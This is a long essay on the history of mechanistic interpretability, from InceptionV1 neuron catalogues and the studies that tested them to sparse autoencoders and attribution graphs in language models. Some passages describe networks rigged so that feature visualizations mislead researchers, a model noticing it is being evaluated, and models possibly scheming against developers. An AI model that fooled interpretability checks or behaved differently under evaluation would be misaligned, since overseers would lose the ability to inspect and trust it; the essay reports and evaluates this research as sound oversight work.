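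Two other studies claim more than their evidence supports. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes neurons in a vision-language model that respond to several shapes and colours, and calls this strong evidence of superposition. These responses are strong evidence that the neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can also become polysemantic by accident or rotation, without superposition. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) attributes the poor scaling of some small classifiers, including MobileNetV2, to their reliance on interference. It found that designs with less interference scaled better, but those designs also differ in other ways.

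Gorton reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders split several polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 into cleaner parts, but presented these as examples and did not test them systematically. Even a systematic result would not prove superposition, because such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in a discussion of language models. For example, they would find $a$ and $b$ in the rotated pair.

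Researchers can sometimes separate a neuron's meanings without knowing why they are mixed. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that replaces a polysemantic channel with several channels, each responding to one of its concepts. PURE, a related method summarized in *Spectral Superposition*, splits a neuron according to the earlier circuits that excite it. If cat faces and car fronts reach neuron 55 along different paths, researchers can name each path and examine the 25 possible connections separately. But both methods start from a neuron already known to be mixed, so they don't help with a feature that is only ever a small part of many neurons, the possibility Olah had raised in 2020.

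## 2020 to 2026: tests of whether neuron explanations are right

The team's catalogue could give neurons the wrong names, as well as miss features spread across many neurons. Other researchers had doubted such names before the team published its first article on circuits, and Olah listed several of their papers in his 2020 talk as a sceptical literature. The disagreement didn't surprise him, since machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects.

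### Doubts from 2018 and 2019

The neurons that look most meaningful may not be the ones a network needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each neuron by how strongly it prefers one category of image. If $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the category that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others, then

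$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron's selectivity score is 1 if it fires for only one category and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network, removing the more selective neurons did less harm (a correlation of −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly reports that removing random neurons from a ResNet-50 did more harm than removing selective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or optimizing images for single neurons, may be misleading.

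But the score measures preference for a category, not for a feature. A curve detector that responds to clocks, cups and car wheels gets a low score even if it detects curves cleanly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing neurons tuned to particular orientations did more harm than removing less tuned ones, as one would expect if line and curve detectors matter. InceptionV1 may also differ from the networks in the original study. Batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales a layer's activations during training, made neurons much less selective, and Google built InceptionV1 a year before the technique appeared.

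In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the appeal of readable single neurons can encourage researchers to rely too much on intuition. They also describe an experiment in which removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some categories, not always the one it preferred, while accuracy on others often rose to compensate. This makes the team's dog-head experiment harder to interpret. Removing one neuron is also a weak test because several neurons may do the same job. Olah's slides don't include the network's results on animals facing left, or its results when the team removed another neuron.

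Another doubt was whether these networks recognize shapes at all. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four networks, including InceptionV1, on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people gave one of the two possible answers, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. InceptionV1 chose the texture 68.8% of the time. The study also cites a network that classifies images from small patches without using their arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it still had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70% of the time, so a classifier can often succeed without recognizing an object part such as a head.

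Olah and colleagues thought many of the sceptical papers were more nuanced than their readers had assumed. The texture result is compatible with real shape detectors, since a network can detect shape and still give texture more weight when the two conflict. InceptionV1 classified the image by its shape in 31.2% of such cases, which would be hard without some sensitivity to shape. But the result makes it more plausible that a neuron labelled a dog detector is detecting fur. Olah and colleagues mentioned that one could test a dog-head neuron with heads rendered from a 3D model. Rendering the same heads without fur would show whether the neuron responds to the shape of the head or to the fur, but the team published no such test.

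The most radical doubt came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They suspected that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the category but that people can't see. To test this, they took a photograph, say of a dog, and changed its pixels very slightly until a trained classifier called it a cat. They labelled the result "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and did the same for the whole training set. Then they trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

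| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| new label set by a fixed rule, such as dog to cat | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier in the last row must have learned its correct answers from the tiny changes, because a classifier that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test a cat. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

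Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also criticized methods that push explanations towards natural-looking images, citing *Feature Visualization* as an example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had suppressed high-frequency patterns in that paper's images. If the network uses some of those patterns to classify photographs, suppressing them removed evidence about what the neurons detect.

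How much this undermines the neurons' names depends on what the invisible patterns are. Goh, a member of the OpenAI team, showed that visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small pieces of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a name like "cat face" would be roughly right but leave out how easily a tiny change can affect the neuron. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use no predictive pattern and only exploit flaws in one model. None of this work shows how much InceptionV1's neurons depend on invisible patterns.

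### Asking people to predict a neuron

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict what the neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that produced its lowest activations. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would also excite it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

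With feature visualizations as the examples, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With real photographs, they got 92% right and answered almost four seconds faster. The photographs were supposed to be a simple baseline. If participants know the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2a-1$$

By this measure they knew the answer 84% of the time with photographs and 64% with visualizations.

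A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants also did about as well on randomly chosen neurons as on neurons picked for being easy to interpret, most of which came from *Feature Visualization*. This is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers had published only the neurons that made sense, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

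The task was easy by design. One of the two photographs was among those that activated the neuron most, and the other was among those that activated it least. Participants could get a perfect score even on the polysemantic neuron 55, because they would see cats and cars among the examples and choose whichever new photograph contained either. The result shows that the strongest images for most neurons have one or a few recognizable things in common, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how they had done it.

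The team had valued feature visualization mainly because it was supposed to show what caused a neuron to activate, which photographs alone could not do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more.

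The researchers recruited 323 people online, and each person saw only one kind of example:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| feature visualizations | 68% |
| photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66% to 67% |

People did better than chance even without examples, perhaps because covering the main object in a photograph often reduces a neuron's activation. Feature visualizations raised their accuracy by eight percentage points, but were not significantly better than the other kinds of example. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that the visualizations give people a better causal understanding. Showing visualizations and photographs together, as the OpenAI team usually did, didn't help either.

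This result is serious for the thousands of neurons that the team named from pictures, but less so for the ten curve detectors. The experiment sampled neurons only from the 3×3 and pooling branches, two of the four in InceptionV1's blocks, and the curve detectors are all in a 5×5 branch. The team also had much more evidence about the curve detectors than nine pictures.

### Newer models and the true level of chance

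In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether better classifiers have clearer neurons than InceptionV1, and found that larger models, larger training sets and newer designs brought no improvement. They repeated the choice between two photographs for nine models, including InceptionV1. For each neuron, 30 people made a prediction after seeing examples that strongly excited it, and the neuron's score was the share of correct answers.

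The scores are hard to compare because participants can score above 50% even when the examples are uninformative. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the images that didn't excite the neuron.

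The earlier scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's own baseline and found that the order reversed, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23 points above. That depends on how one makes the correction. With a baseline $c$ in place of one half, the earlier formula becomes

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

which gives about 57% for both models. The sensible conclusion is that the two models are about equal.

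Nobody seems to have run this control on InceptionV1. Borowski's main finding would stand even if InceptionV1's baseline were also 60%. The share of trials in which participants knew the answer would then fall from 84% to 80% for photographs and from 64% to 55% for visualizations.

Using thirty people to test each neuron is also too expensive for a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues later replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. According to Colin and colleagues, its scores correlate with the human results, and the differences between models come mostly from a small group of neurons that are very hard to interpret. The program can do the task by comparing images, without identifying what a neuron detects, so a high score doesn't mean that a person could name the neuron correctly.

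### Feathers that look like a donut

All these studies assumed that a feature visualization at least shows something the neuron responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it doesn't. They took an output neuron $F$ in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and another, $D$, that responds to donuts. They also trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the process of optimization. This is easy because optimized images start from noise and never look quite natural. With a large constant $k$, the wiring is roughly

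$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is zero and the new neuron $A$ behaves exactly like the feather neuron. During optimization, $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the donut neuron. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a donut, although the neuron responds only to feathers in photographs. The researchers swapped the visualizations of the entire last layer this way, and InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a neuron's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

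Researchers made a ResNet-50's feature visualizations misleading without using a classifier to tell optimized images from photographs. Optimized images usually excite neurons far more than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay silent until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

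Geirhos and colleagues presented the manipulated networks mainly as a proof of concept, and a researcher who read the weights would have a good chance of noticing the extra wiring. Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the OpenAI team studied. The finding about ordinary networks is more worrying. If a visualization of a "cat" neuron shows which features the network detects in cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two layer by layer and found that the network processes visualizations largely along different paths. They concluded that visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs. That conclusion is too strong for the curve detectors, where drawings, photographs and optimized images all gave consistent results, but it is a fair warning about neurons for which a visualization is the main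 evidence.

They also proved a theoretical limit. Feature visualization is reliable only for a very small set of functions, so one must already know a lot about a network before its visualizations can be trusted. A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose that $h(I)$ measures how curved the lines in image $I$ are and $s(I)$ measures how much fur it contains, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a neuron that computes $h$ with one that computes

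$$g(I)=\max\big(h(I),\;0.7\,s(I)\big)$$

Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 only for a perfect curve, so optimization gives the same kind of picture for both. But the second neuron also fires at up to 0.7 for fur, which no picture of its maximum will show.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Photographs can mislead in the same way if researchers look only at the ones that activate a neuron most strongly. In this "interpretability illusion", the top examples suggest a clear meaning that doesn't fit the images that activate the neuron less. CLIP's "East Africa" neuron is a mild case, since its top examples show flags but the images that activate it moderately show mostly people.

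The top examples are a tiny part of what a neuron does. Consider a neuron like the curve detector 3b:379, which would fire roughly 100 million times if one ran all of ImageNet's training photographs through the network. If its activations fall off exactly exponentially, the nine strongest are at least

$$\ln\frac{10^8}{9}\approx 16$$

times as large as the average when it fires. Activations that strong supply only about two millionths of the neuron's total output. A person who names the neuron from nine photographs is assuming that the rest of its output means the same thing.

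The OpenAI team knew about this problem, and its study of the curve detectors is still one of the best answers to it. Cammarata's blind labelling covered the whole range of activation, so it revealed the unexplained 45% of the neuron's output, which a page of top examples would not have shown. Olah and colleagues thought their seven kinds of evidence together met the standards of neuroscience, which seems right for the curve detectors.

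The weights are a useful check because they apply at every level of activation. If the neuron $g$ above existed in InceptionV1, it would probably have large weights from fur detectors, and someone reading them would start to question its name. In early vision, a researcher can trace the weights back to the pixels. In later layers, researchers name a neuron's inputs from the same kind of pictures they use to name the neuron itself, so those names may be wrong too. If each name has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is only about a 35% chance that every name in a ten-neuron circuit is right.

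In 2020, Olah asked on a slide, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" He answered with the dog-head experiment and the hand-written curve detectors. Both are good tests, but they cover a small fraction of the roughly 3,000 neurons he counted as understood. The team named most of the others after a quick look at the kinds of picture that later experiments found least informative about what causes a neuron to respond and about its weaker responses. Many of the names may still be right. A blind test on a random sample of neurons, using photographs from the whole range of activation, would have estimated how many are, and it would have taken much less time than the months the team spent on curves.

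Colin and colleagues have since built a test closer to this. Participants study a feature's top photographs, heat maps and visualization, then either click where they expect the feature to fire in a single new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers and used features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, so it gives no score for InceptionV1. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 86, while four newer models of the same size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80.

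Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. But DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people agreed least about what its features were. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether anyone had understood a feature. For most of InceptionV1's named neurons, the team's confidence is the main evidence outsiders have.

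## 2021 to 2026: the move to language models

By the time the later of these tests came out, Olah had stopped studying image classifiers. He led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left with some colleagues to help start Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models and studies their safety. Five of the nine articles on InceptionV1 and the study of CLIP appeared after he left, so in its busiest months of publishing the team was probably finishing old work more than starting new work.

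### Who moved, and why

Most of the team did not follow Olah to Anthropic. Nine people wrote the InceptionV1 series, and only Olah is also among the 25 who wrote Anthropic's first major paper on how language models work internally. Shan Carter joined Anthropic later. Cammarata and Goh were still working with OpenAI in 2023, but by then they were also studying neurons in a language model.

Olah explained his reasons in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He thought large models were probably the greatest source of risk from AI in the foreseeable future, and that companies would build them whatever he did. He also thought they were qualitatively different from small ones. A large language model sometimes answers a question wrongly but gets it right when the question is reworded. Researchers can't study that problem in a small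 model, which struggles to produce a coherent sentence. He estimated that safety researchers who wait for other people's models end up working on systems that are one to three years old.

In the first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues start from the growing use of models such as GPT-3, whose makers keep discovering unexpected behaviour years after training. They cite the InceptionV1 work as a predecessor and note that language models have had no comparable project. The group wrote on the project's front page, as quoted in the forum post *Transformer Circuits*, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when he and Olah founded the company, they decided to apply interpretability to "the emerging area of language".

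No one says in these accounts that the vision work had stalled. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't, since people who have just founded a company to build large models have an obvious reason to describe the move as a choice rather than a retreat. So it helps to look at what else Olah said at the time.

When asked which objection worried him most, he named scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. He also named polysemantic neurons, and said nobody knew why they formed. He said he was more than 50% optimistic, and "probably slightly delusionally" so.

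The move to language models makes more sense as a response to problems of scale given that Olah expected larger models to have cleaner neurons. He thought weak models entangle things partly because they lack the capacity to form good abstractions, and that features often become "crisper" as models improve. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on image models two years later and found no such improvement. Olah also described the field as full of easy discoveries in every direction, and rated progress on language models as one of the more valuable ones.

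The evidence better supports the view that language models had become the systems that mattered, and that the researchers took the unsolved problems of the vision work with them. The order of events fits this too. Olah first joined a company devoted to large models, and told the interviewer that he had switched to studying language models only "very recently". The experience with InceptionV1 had more influence on how the new group worked than on the decision to study language models. The group began with the smallest language models it could find a use for, instead of cataloguing the neurons of a full-sized one.

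### Why attention heads were readable

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer gives every token a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information from one token to another. They alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain ordinary neurons and work on each token separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers of each kind. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

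An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. If $x_i$ is the list for token $i$, a head adds to it

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\big(x_i^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,x_j\big)$$

The softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to the earlier token $j$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. A researcher can study the two separately.

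Now take a model with a single attention layer. Let $t_i$ stand for token $i$ as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token itself and 0 for the rest. The matrix $W_E$ turns this into the residual stream, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream back into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying everything out gives

$$\text{scores}_i=W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\;\big(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,t_j$$

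The first term can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The matrix in the large brackets is a table with a row and a column for each token, and it lists how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A second table of the same size, $W_E^TW_Q^TW_KW_E$, lists how strongly each token attends to every other token.

Attention heads could be analysed because both sides of each table are tokens, and nobody has to work out what a token means before reading the number. The pixels in InceptionV1's first layer didn't need interpreting either. Analysing these small models didn't require Olah's first step, understanding all the neurons.

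The multiplication is also more accurate than it was in the vision work. The expanded weights of InceptionV1 are only approximate because they skip a ReLU. Attention layers add their results to the residual stream without a ReLU, so the products are exact once the attention shares are known, leaving aside a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues also ignored. They call these products "virtual weights" and can compute them even between distant layers.

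With two attention layers, heads can build on each other, and the group found one mechanism that did most of this work. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and that a later sentence has just reached "D":

1. A head in the first layer has already copied to each position a record of the token before it. The position of the earlier "urs" therefore carries the information that "D" came before.
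2. A head in the second layer looks for positions whose record matches the present token, "D", and finds the earlier "urs".
3. It copies what it finds there, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

The group called the second-layer head an induction head. To check their explanation, they gave the model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row. The model couldn't have learned the order of these tokens from its training text, but the heads still found the right earlier positions. Much like the drawn curves used to test InceptionV1, the random tokens remove everything that usually accompanies the pattern of interest.

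Even so, the account was not quite complete, because a programming error left some of the connections between heads out of one diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to several earlier tokens.

### What carried over from vision

The new group kept the idea of features joined into circuits and continued to read the weights. Even the grids of weights have a counterpart in transformers, with one number for each attention head instead of one for each relative position, as in InceptionV1. A convolution always reads from the same offsets, whereas the positions an attention head reads from depend on the content.

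Feature visualization did not transfer to language models. It increases a neuron's activation by changing pixels in tiny steps, and text can't be changed this way because there is nothing in between one word and another. Researchers therefore relied more on dataset examples, and they had to intervene inside the model to get causal evidence.

The move to language models also meant losing the use of rotational symmetry. In the interview, Olah gave the symmetry of the curve detectors, which are rotated copies of one another, as his best example of how researchers might cope with larger networks. Language models may have repeating patterns of their own, but text has no equivalent of rotation, the pattern that had saved the most labour in image models.

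### The neurons were worse

Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers to simplify their models, and called this a major weakness. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers, so less than the remaining third can be understood from attention alone. To go further, the group needed neurons it could interpret individually, and it had found few.

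The group had some reason to hope that neurons in language models would be interpretable. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so it has more room for features. Each neuron also has its own non-linear function, which should encourage features to line up with neurons, as in InceptionV1. But apart from some neurons near the beginning of the model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, the group struggled to form any hypothesis about what the neurons did. Amodei describes the vast majority as an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

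In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages that excited a neuron of the older model GPT-2 and had it write an explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual activity. This was close to a blind test of the explanations, which nobody had run on the names given to InceptionV1's neurons. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000, or about a third of one per cent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where a perfect prediction scores 1. GPT-4 may have missed good explanations that a person would have found, so the true share is probably higher, but it is very unlikely to be near Olah's figure of 80% for early vision.

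Superposition would explain the difference, since it affects rare features most. Most of what a language model needs to represent, such as a particular chemist or error message, is irrelevant to nearly every sentence it processes. The problem had been milder in InceptionV1.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the 2021 interview, Olah wondered whether there was a way to "unfold" a network into a larger one without polysemantic neurons. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do this for one layer at a time. Amodei says it came from signal processing, and that Anthropic and others found this use for it in parallel.

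Let $x$ be the activity of a layer, now meaning the whole list of numbers for one token. The autoencoder rewrites it as

$$x\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, which stands for one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. $M$ can be many times larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the directions $d_i$, the detectors $e_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to minimize, over a very large number of tokens,

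$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features. Without the second penalty the method would be useless, because when there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to combine them to produce the same activity.

The pentagon from the toy models, in which five features share two dimensions, shows what the penalty does. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at full strength. The autoencoder can correctly represent this as 1 times $d_1$, but it can also reach exactly the same point by adding 1.62 times each of the two neighbouring directions, $d_2$ and $d_5$. The feature values add up to 1 in the correct reconstruction and 3.24 in the other, so the correct one has the lower penalty.

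The penalty also does some damage. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the best value of $f$ minimizes $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives

$$f=1-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the autoencoder gives 0.9 instead of 1, even if its direction is exactly right. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed variants, called gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, that reduce this shrinkage. A more basic difficulty is that researchers have to choose $\lambda$ and $M$ because the network doesn't determine them, whereas the number of neurons in InceptionV1 was already fixed.

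*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. A dictionary of about 4,000 features included separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. With larger dictionaries, some features split into several more specific ones, so it's unclear how large a complete catalogue would have to be.

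A year later Anthropic did the same to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Feature visualization was supposed to provide this kind of causal evidence, but this result is arguably better evidence because it shows how the feature affects the rest of the model.

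*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. The InceptionV1 team mostly skipped the first step because the network was already divided into neurons. Sparse autoencoders perform that step, but describing the parts and testing the descriptions remain difficult. They also greatly increase the work. Amodei puts the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million. At one minute each, examining them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Anthropic now uses AI systems to label the features, although in 2021 Olah called automation "not my favorite option", partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves.

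### How much is left over

Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features would cover at most about 3% of them. Even 30 million is a generous count, because Templeton and colleagues report that about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million that did. All of these features describe a single point halfway through the model.

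The autoencoders' reconstructions also missed up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Similarly, CLIP had recognized San Francisco, but no one could find where in the network it did so.

Variance is a poor guide to how much the missing activity matters, because even a small part could carry something essential. A better test is to replace the original activity with the reconstruction and measure how well the model still works. This is close to the rebuilding standard that one could apply to InceptionV1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran this test at OpenAI on GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, a large loss from replacing the activity at only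 one layer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which Anthropic built to study how features act on each other. The researchers train a replacement for the MLP layers that uses sparse features, add correction terms for its errors, and trace which features excited which others as the model reached an answer. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

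Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged what was satisfying themselves, and the prompts were mostly short, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understand. Anthropic said at the time that a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze.

An attribution graph also falls short of what the InceptionV1 team wanted. It explains one answer to one prompt, much as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had explained a network's response to one photograph. The graphs take the attention shares as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens, which researchers had been able to work out in the small models of 2021.

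### Whether to keep trying for everything

In 2025 Neel Nanda, one of the best-known researchers in the field, gave up the goal of completely explaining models. Nanda was the second author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him that September, said Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the programme was "probably dead".

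Kramár's team had already made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a progress update he lists among his posts, describes the team's attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A plain linear classifier on the model's raw activity did better than one that used the autoencoder's features. The features may still be good descriptions of the model, but the result casts some doubt on one of the main arguments for understanding a model, which is that it will help to catch problems.

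By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic work. The team would pick problems that bear directly on whether very capable AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet could sometimes detect that it was being evaluated, which makes an evaluation less informative. Researchers addressed this by adding a suitable direction to the model's activity, a simple method that worked better than more complex ones.

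This reverses the position of *Zoom In*, which Olah repeated in the 80,000 Hours interview, that a statement about a network should be judged by whether it is true, not whether it is useful. But Olah had also described something like Nanda's programme as a fallback. If researchers couldn't understand a whole model, he said, they might understand one slice of it, such as whether it was being manipulative. If even that failed, they might still catch some of the problems some of the time. Anthropic's stated target has moved in the same direction. Amodei wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is far less than explaining every part.

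The record of the vision work partly supports the pragmatists. In 2021, Olah was asked whether interpretability had ever been used to make a system better. He said there were examples of it catching a concern, but he didn't know of any where this had led to a fix. That is a fair criticism of the approach after three years of work on InceptionV1.

Critics reply that it is too early to ask for useful results. A commenter on the team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. This is a good argument against demanding a plan for every project, though it applies equally to a programme that was never going to work. The later forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that if researchers have to beat simple methods that ignore a model's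 insides, they will keep whatever beats them, whether or not it taught them anything. High-low frequency detectors illustrate the problem, since no proxy task would have led anyone to look for them.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 measurement, argues for continuing this work. He says researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which of two explanations of what a model is doing is right, for example whether it is scheming against its developers. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing out messages, and studying the model's internals to using a proper debugger. He also thinks reports of failure are premature, because researchers are finding simpler circuits than before.

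His main evidence comes from a different kind of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed everything the model didn't need for the task. The remaining circuits were small enough to read in full. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

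Sparse weights address two of the worst problems of the vision work at their source. The long tail of small weights is mostly gone, and there is less reason to suspect that a neuron with only a handful of inputs has a second meaning. But the researchers estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they have not managed to keep the sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

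That is far too small for a modern language model, but larger than InceptionV1. A weight-sparse network of that size might be the best candidate yet for a complete explanation. So far, though, Gao and colleagues have explained circuits for tasks they picked by hand, and have not explained everything else the same models do.

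## 2024 to 2026: the return to image models with sparse autoencoders

Unlike Gao and his colleagues, who trained new networks to be readable, Liv Gorton returned to InceptionV1. In 2024 she trained sparse autoencoders on its five early vision layers. The OpenAI team had surveyed those layers neuron by neuron, so Gorton could compare her features with neurons that already had names.

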